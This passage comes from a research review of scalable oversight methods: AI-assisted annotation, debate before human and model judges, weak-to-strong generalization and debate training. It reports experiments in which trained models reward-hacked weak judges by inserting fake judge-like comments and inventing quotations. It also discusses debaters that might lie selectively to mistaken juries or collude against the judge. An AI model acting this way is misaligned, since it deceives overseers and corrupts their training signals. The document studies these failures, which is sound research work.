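A third round of experiments suggests that practice mattered a great deal. Single annotators working alone scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%, and 74.1% on the 280 difficult sentences. When annotators labelled the difficult sentences by majority vote and the model labelled the rest, the total rose to 90.3%. Showing annotators quotations raised this only to 90.5%, and no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences. Annotators who saw everything, including the model's verdict and confidence, scored 70.0% on those sentences, significantly below the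 74.1% scored by those working alone.

Practised annotators may have learned to find the same evidence themselves, so that the quotations added little. They also got more answers right on their own, so wrong verdicts could lead them to change more correct answers. The pool may have improved partly because weaker annotators stopped taking part, and the study can't separate that from learning. Either way, a developer who tested this kind of help on newcomers and then kept using it would have overestimated its value within a few rounds.

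### Whether the reference labels favoured people

People also wrote the reference labels used to calculate all of these accuracy figures, so any mistake they shared with the annotators would count against the model.

To make the labels reliable, the researchers used a separate group of raters specifically trained in fact-checking. Three of them judged each sentence, and the majority verdict became the reference label. The researchers dropped any sentence that even one rater thought had nothing to check. They also reviewed some of the labels themselves and found them very accurate, but give no error rate.

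These steps probably make the labels good enough for the comparison on the full set, where the model led by seven points. The result on the 280 difficult sentences is more sensitive to labeling mistakes. The annotators led there by about 30 sentences, and correcting one shared mistake would take a correct answer from them and give one to the model. About 15 such corrections would erase their lead.

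About 5% of the reference labels could plausibly be wrong, particularly for sentences the model found hard. If each rater were right 85% of the time and they erred independently, the majority of three would be wrong on 6% of sentences. Only some of those mistakes would favour the annotators, so their lead is more likely to be overstated than nonexistent. The researchers could test this by having specialists recheck the sentences where the annotators and the model disagreed, without telling them where each label came from.

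This problem affects the comparison between kinds of help less, because every group labelled the same sentences and was scored against the same reference labels. It can still affect the comparison, since a wrong reference label also changes which of the model's verdicts count as right.

### Written comments in place of many scores

Annotators who explain what is wrong with an output provide more information than those who only score it, so developers might need fewer judgements. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested this on two tasks with no single right answer. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote short stories, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for alignment experiments. A stronger Claude model took the place of the human expert, commenting on and scoring each output.

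In their most successful method, the model under training also supplied its own grader:

1. The expert comments on and scores a first batch of outputs, and a copy of the model learns to grade by imitating these reviews.
2. The model trains against the copy's scores for a few hundred steps.
3. The expert reviews a fresh batch of the model's latest outputs, and the copy learns from those reviews too.
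4. Training continues with the updated grader, and the cycle repeats.

The fresh reviews correct the grader once the model has begun to find outputs that it overrates.

Ye and Benton measured how much of the gap was recovered between the untrained model and one trained directly on the expert's scores. Training directly on those scores took on the order of 100,000 reviews. They also tried putting guidance based on the expert's reviews into the grader's prompt instead of training the grader on the reviews.

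| Grader | Gap recovered, stories | Gap recovered, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| No expert reviews | 8% | 39% |
| Guidance in its prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer reviews | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Trained on the reviews | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Guidance in the prompt did not help on the research plans, where a grader with no expert reviews did at least as well. Training the grader worked on both tasks, apparently because of the written comments. On the stories, a grader trained only on scores started to mislead the model within 200 steps of every update, even with as many reviews as the most expensive version of the main method. A grader trained only on comments did as well as one trained on both comments and scores.

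The experiments included only one or two training runs per method, and the expert also judged the final results. They therefore show that comments efficiently pass on an expert's judgement, including its mistakes.

The saving could also be smaller with human experts. The Claude expert wrote a full review for every output, whether a version used few outputs or many, so fewer outputs always meant less work. People can score a story much faster than they can explain the score. The smallest version of the main method began with 3,000 reviews and added 1,500 at each update. At ten minutes per review, the first batch alone would take a person 500 hours.

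## Debates before human judges

In Recchia and colleagues' first study, people who had read a case for each answer seemed less likely to accept a model's wrong answer. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei had already based an oversight protocol on a similar idea in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two equally capable models argue for opposing answers to a question, making short statements and attacking each other's. A person reads the exchange and picks the winner. Because only one model can win, each benefits from exposing the other's errors.

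### Why the liar should lose

The proposal's central premise is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to keep a whole story consistent, while an opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. If one model claims that the shop's script works, the other doesn't have to explain all forty lines. It can point to the line that reads the date and raise the case of a customer who has none. The owner can't check the code, but can easily check whether the list contains such a customer.

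Debate can also reduce a long argument to a part short enough for a person to judge. If an argument has 1,000 steps and each exchange halves the disputed part, ten exchanges leave a single step. Irving, Christiano and Amodei made this idea precise with complexity theory. A judge who can make only quick checks and hears from one model can settle the problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that most computer scientists believe is far larger.

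The halving works only if the judge gets the last step right and the honest debater knows which half contains the error. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described how the second condition can fail. A dishonest debater can offer a long argument for a false conclusion with a flaw that neither side can locate, so the honest debater has nothing specific to attack. Irving thinks experiments since the original proposal have been underpowered to detect this problem.

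### The usual comparison

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer and the judge can question the model. The assigned answer is wrong half the time. Consultancy is meant to resemble ordinary RLHF, where a model earns reward by convincing one person and no opponent points out its mistakes.

A judge who always trusts the consultant scores only 50%, so this is a fair test of discernment but an easier baseline to beat than the open consultancy that Recchia and colleagues recommend.

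### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

The first experiments with people were discouraging. Two 2022 studies by Alicia Parrish and colleagues used long stories from QuALITY, the reading test Bowman and colleagues also used. Judges with limited access to the story read an argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. They were no more accurate than people who saw no arguments, and adding a round of counter-arguments did not help either.

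Julian Michael and colleagues got a better result in 2023 with human debaters. The debaters could read the whole story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the short quotations they chose to reveal. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% for people who answered without the story or a debate. Judges became more accurate when the researchers optimised the debaters to be more persuasive, which is consistent with the original premise.

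The quotations probably explain much of this success. A judge who can trust that quotations are genuine has a little reliable evidence, and the story usually contains more evidence for the true answer. Many of the tasks that motivate scalable oversight have no equivalent to these quotations. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael gives the example of a long report on public policy or scientific experimentation. Such a report might cite real papers, but a quotation cannot settle whether an experiment supports the conclusion someone has drawn from it.

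### People who start out wrong

Judges in the story experiments had little reason to favour either answer beforehand. Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 and had them assess factual claims about it using AI debates or consultancies. Judges were about ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. The benefit was larger for those with mainstream beliefs, but sceptics who had misjudged a claim also moved towards the right answer.

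*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used subjects on which people's beliefs are probably weaker, such as nuclear fusion and images of black holes. Participants first said whether they accepted a general claim, for instance that humans have built aircraft that fly faster than sound. The researchers kept roughly equal numbers of right and wrong answers, dropping some responses at random where necessary.

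Participants then chose between two specific statements. In one case, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it had funded research into such flights and concluded they weren't viable. Participants read three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with at most 100 words per turn, and chose again. They were told not to look anything up. The debater with the false statement also had to defend the false general claim. It argued that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist", while its opponent cited Concorde.

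| | People | Right before | Right after | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 → 73 |
| Debate, same question afterwards | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 → 68 |
| Debate, related question afterwards | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 → 57 |

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% was statistically significant (p = 0.028 after correction for the number of tests). Encouragingly, 19 of the 54 people who had first picked the false statement switched to the true one, while only four of the other 38 switched to the false one. If people had guessed again after the debate, similar shares of both groups would have switched.

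Consultancy did move people about equally in both directions. It corrected 16 of the 39 who started out wrong and misled 18 of the 41 who started out right. One would expect this if people tended to follow a consultant that was wrong half the time. Their confidence still rose by 16 points, more than it did after debate.

But 57.6% is close to the 50% expected by chance. With 92 people, the 95% margin of error is about ten points, so the result doesn't show that this group judged better than chance after the debate. The group had started below chance, partly because the researchers wrote the false statements to be plausible. The people with the wrong general belief improved most, from 20% to 44%, but were still wrong more often than right.

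Two more groups in the same study give a steadier estimate. People in these groups answered the question, read a debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone, so comparing their first two answers repeats the experiment.

| | People | Right before | Right after reading the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Later discussed it with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
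| Later discussed it with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| All three groups | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% |

Neither of the added groups improved significantly by itself. Together, the 324 people gained about ten points, and their final accuracy was above chance, with a margin of error of about five points. Carro and colleagues did not report this combined figure. It suggests that debate helps people on such questions, but that the headline gain of sixteen points is probably too high. Debate closed about a fifth of the gap between these people's unaided accuracy and full agreement with the known answers.

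The study's claim that the benefit carries over to related questions has much less support. After reading about the American ban, for example, a participant might have to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. People answered correctly 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance (p = 1.0 corrected, about 0.14 uncorrected). Carro and colleagues argue that the benefit transferred, since this score is so close to the 57.6% for people asked the same question. But the difference between the two groups could plausibly be 13 to 15 points in either direction, and neither group clearly beat chance.

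The researchers wrote the statements in the questions from sources they considered reliable, but didn't have specialists check them. Each statement is a simple fact that someone could look up, so the study doesn't show how debate works on a problem with many steps.

### Juries

Human accuracy was highest when judges' votes were combined. Carro and colleagues sorted 216 people from these three groups, after the fact, into 72 trios whose members had read the same debate. The trios' majority votes were correct 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When each vote was weighted by the judge's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it (p = 0.028 for the before-to-after increase with either method).

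If judges are each right 58.6% of the time and err independently, a majority of three should be right about 63% of the time, which is almost exactly how well the trios did. Weighting gained only two trios out of 72, too few to recommend one method over the other. Confidence was still related to accuracy. In a pool of people who had read debates, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 75.0% of those whose confidence was at least 85 out of 100, who made up a little over a quarter of the pool.

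Even with weighted votes, trios in which most members had started with the wrong general belief were right 19% of the time before the debate and 44% afterwards, compared with 72% and 86% for the other trios. A developer could leave people who held the wrong belief off the jury, but would have no way to identify them on a question beyond everyone's expertise.

Live discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. In one group, two to four people talked for three to ten minutes in a chat room with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. People who instead read arguments from two other models, one arguing for each statement, went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

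### The same debates before model judges

Carro and colleagues also showed the debates to language models, most of them weaker than the debaters.

| Judge | Right before | Right after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
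| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < 0.01 |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Gemma, a small open model, fell to about chance accuracy, and two other small open models also became less accurate, though not significantly. The larger models had little to gain because they could already answer most of the questions correctly. This fits the view that debate helps when it supplies information the judge lacks, and it may explain why people benefited more.

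Someone who had asked any of the first five models which statement was true, and copied the reply, would have been right about 85% of the time or more. Comparing that figure with the human judges' accuracy is somewhat unfair to debate, which is meant for cases where nobody can trust a model's direct answer. Even so, people who read a debate between two copies of a stronger model picked up only a small part of the information that model probably contained.

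The researchers instructed some model judges to hold the false general belief, to imitate people who start out wrong. Debate then lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13% to 8% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 4% to 20%. The researchers had told these judges both to answer from their assigned perspective and to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. The results may therefore reflect how each model handled these conflicting instructions more than how it weighed the arguments.

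When copies of one model discussed their judgments, those in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, and a larger panel didn't fix this. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the rates were 16.5% for right answers and 8.6% for wrong ones. In panels that mixed five different models, the rates were 11.1% and 27.8%, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed panels also gave each judge a different personal background to imitate, so the improvement could have come from either kind of variety.

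### Rhetoric aimed at the judge

The debaters in these experiments tried to persuade the judge, but neither side was given techniques chosen to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave one side such techniques in debates about detective stories with known culprits. One model accused the culprit, and another accused an innocent suspect. Both worked from the same story facts and were told not to invent any.

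The researchers rewrote one side's arguments in a style meant to trigger a known bias, such as taking length or technical-sounding language as a sign of quality, and left the other side's text unchanged. They tried four styles, sometimes on the side accusing the culprit and sometimes on the side accusing the innocent suspect. Each of the 369 participants read one debate and received a bonus for naming the culprit.

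Across all four styles, the rhetoric moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002). A side that would normally win half its debates would win about 59% if it used such rhetoric and 41% if its opponent did. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the 324 participants were right 58.6% of the time after a debate. A shift of the same size towards the liar would reduce their accuracy to chance, although the two studies used very different questions.

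No single style had a statistically significant effect. The four estimates ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but each was based on about 80 people who had seen that style, too few to confirm an effect of this size. The study supports the claim that rhetoric of this kind works, but doesn't show which styles are responsible. The debates also came from only four stories.

Liu and colleagues screened the debates before any person saw them. Six language models judged each rewritten debate, and the researchers regenerated it unless at least one model moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away. The 8.6 points therefore estimate the effect of rhetoric that had already swayed a model, and arbitrary changes of style would probably do less. But a debater trained to win would go through a similar selection, because training rewards whatever sways the judge. The result suggests that a debater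 could practise on model judges and use what it learned on people.

In the experiment, only one debater at a time used the rhetoric. In training, both debaters could learn it, and the effects might cancel, but only if it helped both sides equally. A debater with weak evidence may have more to gain from distracting the judge. An experiment in which both sides use the rhetoric would test whether the effects cancel.

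### Irving and Yudkowsky on much stronger debaters

In August 2026, Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of such plans, for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records Yudkowsky's opening claim that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them can achieve "superalignment", the alignment of systems far more capable than people. Irving, now chief scientist at the organisation Resolution, signalled strong disagreement. They then discussed several subjects at length, including scalable oversight.

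Irving does not think the present course of AI development is safe. When 80,000 Hours asked him when the right time to slow it down would be, he answered "Now". He considers AI companies' alignment plans plausible but sees little evidence that they will scale to superintelligence.

The best case for debate begins with how little the judge has to do. The judge only has to settle the small point on which two superhuman debaters disagree, and doesn't have to understand the whole argument. The judge also doesn't have to be right every time. In a 2025 outline of a safety case based on debate, Irving and three colleagues at UK AISI considered an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Their argument depends on the agent being mostly honest after training, staying that way in use, and working where a few errors do no great harm. Theorists can also change the rules of debate when they find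 a flaw, as Irving and two others did in 2025 with a version designed to limit the long arguments whose errors nobody can find.

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued the opposing case. He said that a system trained for people's approval also learns their regular errors, and that a more capable system finds more cases where approval doesn't match the truth. He also doubted that anyone could keep highly capable AI systems working against each other. Two debaters that could reason accurately about each other's behaviour might both do better by cooperating against the judge. Training a system to win debates honestly would also not show that it was trying to do what its developers wanted, which is what intent alignment requires.

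Much of this disagreement depends on whether judges' errors are scattered or concentrated where a debater can find them. If judges are right 58.6% of the time and their errors follow no pattern, a debater that can choose a side wins more often by telling the truth, and over enough debates even that small advantage could reward honesty. But in the study by Carro and colleagues, juries were right 86% of the time when most members began with a correct general belief and 44% when most began with a false one. A debater that could distinguish these juries would win most often by being honest with the first kind and lying to the second. Developers who checked a random sample of its answers would find it honest in most cases, and would detect the lies only if they knew the correct answers to the questions the jury got wrong.

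## Experiments with a weaker model in place of the human

Each person in Liu and colleagues' experiment read one debate. Training a model to debate takes many thousands of verdicts, and researchers need new ones whenever they change the rules, so they often use a weaker language model as the judge instead of a human. The model costs little to run, and they can rerun it at any time. They can also choose questions that they know the answers to but the weaker model often gets wrong, which lets them score every verdict. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) made about five million model calls to compare protocols on nine tasks.

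Replacing the human with a weak model assumes that the model would misjudge the same kinds of output as a person and be swayed by the same arguments. The annotator approved the shop's script because it looked tidy and they couldn't run it. A weak model might reject it over a harmless line. A strong model trained on the weak model's labels would then learn to avoid such lines, and the experiment would reveal little about what it would learn from people.

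### Training on a weak model's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether a strong model inherits the mistakes of a weak supervisor. The experiment, at OpenAI, had three steps:

1. The researchers trained a small model on correct labels for a task, then had it label new examples, some of them wrongly.
2. They trained a larger model, the student, on those flawed labels.
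3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could do.

The scale for the gap recovered runs from the small model's performance at the bottom to this last copy's performance at the top. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary training | What improved it |
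|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment | Often over 50% for the largest students | Reinforcing the student's own confident predictions |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the smallest supervisors, up to 40% or more when the models were close in size | Training a chain of models, each larger than the last |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people preferred | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Further training on text without labels |

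Large "student" models trained on labels from a weaker "supervisor" model almost always outperform the supervisor. A large model has often already learned how to do a task from ordinary text, so the labels mainly have to indicate which task the researchers want. On language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and largest student, the student recovered a median of about 25% of the gap between the supervisor's performance and that of the same student model trained on correct labels. Reinforcing the student's confident predictions, even where they contradicted the supervisor's labels, raised this to nearly 80%.

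The weak result on the third task matters most for intent alignment, because that task is to build a reward model. Random errors in the human preferences used for testing probably don't explain the weak result, since they have little effect on the gap recovered. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF will probably scale poorly to models that outperform people. But they measured only the reward model's accuracy and did not train a language model against it.

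### When the student copies its supervisor

Students often agreed with their supervisors at a higher rate than the supervisors were right, so they must have repeated some of the supervisors' mistakes. When the two models were far apart in size, the student's true accuracy could rise and then fall during the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 more percentage points of the gap on language tasks and about 5 on reward modelling. But finding that moment requires correct labels, which a real supervisor of a stronger model wouldn't have. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly concludes from theory that the weak model's quality limits the strong model, and that too much training makes the strong model fit the weak model's errors.

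Larger students copied fewer of the weaker model's mistakes than smaller ones did. This encouraging result may come from using a small model in place of the human. A large model has probably had little reason to learn how a particular small model errs, but it has learned from text full of human mistakes. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that future models may imitate people more easily than their students imitated small models. If so, their results overstate how well human supervision would work.

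Students also improve more when their supervisors make different mistakes from their own. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) repeated the training with 12 pairs of small open models on 15 tasks. The students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, although their supervisors' accuracy was only 79.2%. Training on correct labels gave 86.3%, so the students closed a little under half of the gap between their supervisors' accuracy and that figure. The more the two models' errors overlapped before training, the less the student improved (r = −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for differences in accuracy).

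In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) looked for errors that a student model had probably not copied from a confident supervisor. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how strongly it preferred the better of two answers. Then they counted the student's errors where the student scored below 0.25 but the supervisor scored between 0.25 and 0.75. These cases made up 0.2% to 46% of the student's errors, depending on the dataset and the training method. In the setting with 46%, at most 54% of the student's errors could have been mistakes that both models made confidently.

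These confident errors were most common where the student's scores varied most (rank correlation 0.93). They correlated less strongly with how closely the student's scores followed the supervisor's (0.60, not significant). The first correlation is partly built in, because a student whose scores all lie near 0.5 can't be confidently wrong. It also comes from only eight settings, all with Llama models. Osooli and colleagues call these errors "deception", but a confident mistake doesn't require an intention to mislead. Their measure helps developers find errors where the supervisor gave little guidance, but it doesn't show how often students copy the supervisor's confident mistakes.

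### Weak judges on nine tasks

In their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate helps a weak model judge a stronger one, without training any of the models for the task. Two copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for opposing answers. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models (Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B).

Judges were more accurate with debate than with ordinary consultancy on every task, but not reliably more accurate than when they answered alone. On reading tasks where only the debaters could see the article, debate helped every judge except Gemma, but giving the judge the article helped more. On tasks such as maths and logic, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw, debate gave GPT-3.5 a small advantage (p = 0.037), gave Gemini 1.0 Pro no significant advantage, and made Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate. More rounds of argument didn't help,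 and stronger debaters raised accuracy only slightly.

The clearest evidence for debate came from experiments where the stronger model chose which answer to defend. On the tasks without a hidden article or images, it chose the correct answer 84% of the time. In open consultancy, where it had no opponent, judges were about as likely to believe it when it was wrong as when it was right. A judge that always agreed with it would score 84% but approve every mistake, and training on that judge's verdicts would reinforce those mistakes. When the model had an opponent, judges rejected far more of the wrong answers but also rejected some right ones.

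### A critic that is free to agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) did not make any model defend an assigned answer, a requirement that makes ordinary consultancy easy to beat. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it, and a second copy of the model, the critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the judge heard only from the proposer. The tasks were 976 programming problems and the 120 visual puzzles of the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, all with answers that a program can check.

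Elasky and colleagues measured the judges by macro-F1 because a judge that approves everything can still have high accuracy. F1 combines the share of the judge's "correct" verdicts that were right with the share of correct solutions it approved. Macro-F1 averages this with the same figure for "incorrect" verdicts. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves every solution has 70% accuracy but a macro-F1 of 0.41.

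| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Judge checked the solution itself, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b | Programming | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
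| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

The last column covers a reviewed sample of correct verdicts. In the three successful pairs, the judges' approval rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 points, while their rejection rate for right ones barely changed. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge and the judge checks what the critic says. They formulated this rule after seeing five results, and both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show whether each is necessary.

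The size of the gain also depends on the prompt. With a simpler prompt for the first pair, the judge did better in consultancy, and debate's advantage fell to 7.3 points. Judges who saw only the opening statements reached nearly the same verdicts, so rebuttals made no measurable difference.

In the successful pairs, the judges' macro-F1 was within three points of their critics'. Most of the critics' errors were approvals of wrong solutions, so the judges still approved wrong solutions largely where the critics did. A developer could have used the critic's verdict directly and done about as well. The judge is useful only if the critic might mislead it, and nobody had trained these critics to win.

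### Training on a judge's verdicts

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained the critic to win. RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is RLHF with a model supplying the rewards. Reward hacking here means that the trained model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard competition-style maths problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they left unchanged and which could solve about 67% of the test problems itself.

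In debate training, one model plays both roles:

1. As solver, it writes a solution.
2. As critic, it writes a short attack on that solution.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is the rest.

In the comparison condition, the judge saw only the solution. A third version earned rewards for matching the known answer.

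| Source of reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on known answers. The two-point gain is modest. Debate's more important benefit was that accuracy stayed close to its peak later in training, whereas with the judge alone it fell even as rewards kept rising. A developer without known answers can't tell when accuracy peaks, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is much safer to use.

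The solver trained with the judge alone learned to insert comments made to look as if they came from the judge or a critic. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Debate prevented this, but in early trials without a word limit, the critic learned to write longer and longer attacks and won almost every time. The main experiments therefore limited critiques to 150 words, which can also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

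The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to 50 words. The critic then made up quotations and attributed them to the solution, and the judge often accepted them as real. Letting the solver reply restored most of the lost accuracy, even though its replies relied on capital letters and accusations. Instructions had little effect on these behaviors. For example, a critic told to confirm correct solutions stopped doing so as training went on, because it received no reward for agreeing.

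Part of debate's stability might come from slower training. To keep the two roles stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate by three quarters and trained the solver on only half of each batch. These changes could delay reward hacking as well as learning. But accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and held up well afterwards, which a delay alone would not obviously produce. In a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, accuracy rose, but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. Kenton's team attributes the difference to that study's easier problems and weaker models. More training runs are needed to show which result is typical.

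### Wider gaps and more similar errors

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how oversight changes as the overseen model becomes more capable than its overseer. They had models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to maintain it. They rated the models on the results using Elo, the chess rating system, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about ten games in eleven. To measure general capability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between chatbots' answers, and fitted lines relating those ratings to the models' Elo ratings in each game.

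In debates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at winning. In a game about hiding malicious functions in code, extra capability helped the attacker more than the inspector. Engels and colleagues estimated a 51.7% chance that debate would successfully oversee a system 400 points above its overseer in general capability, compared with 9% to 14% for the other three games. Debate's higher figure is not evidence that it is much safer, because a judge who flips a coin wins half of all debates, which makes 51.7% barely better than no oversight. The estimate also assumes that the fitted lines continue and that the debaters actually oppose each other.

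A judge can be unsuitable for reasons other than limited capability. Goel and colleagues had nine model judges mark other models' written answers to exam questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own (average r = 0.84), and this relationship weakened but remained after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Qwen model had scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41%, compared with 51% for the Llama model).

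Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models from different developers and found that the errors of more capable models overlapped more. Their measure extends error consistency, described earlier, by counting two wrong answers as alike only when the models favour the same wrong option. If the trend continues, choosing a judge from another company will offer less and less protection against shared errors. The evidence comes from multiple-choice tests and models released by early 2025, so it doesn't show how similar the leading models of late 2026 are.

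### How well weak models stand in for people

Human and model judges are both less accurate with ordinary consultancy than with debate, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes, but they may fail for different reasons. In consultancies with human judges, many errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. The model judges in Elasky's two unsuccessful pairs could see the whole problem but often didn't check it.

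The agreement does not extend to whether debate improves on the judge's first answer. The debates that helped people in Carro and colleagues' experiment significantly helped only one of the model judges, so the conclusion could have depended on which model replaced the human. The models knew more to begin with, so this doesn't prove that people and models weigh arguments differently, but it does make a result from one model judge a poor estimate of how much debate would help people.

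A weaker model's weaknesses may carry over to humans better than its average gains do. Liu and colleagues found that rhetoric selected for having swayed at least one model also shifted human verdicts. The long attacks and invented quotations that fooled Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite are therefore worth testing on people, even if the two-point gain in accuracy would not be the same with a human judge.

Developers may also use weak models as supervisors in practice. Kenton's team suggests that companies could have each generation of models judge the next, in which case the experiments would no longer need to assume that weak models make the same kinds of mistakes as people. But the judge and the model it trains would probably have similar architectures and training data, and Goel's results suggest that such a judge would tend to approve mistakes it would have made itself.
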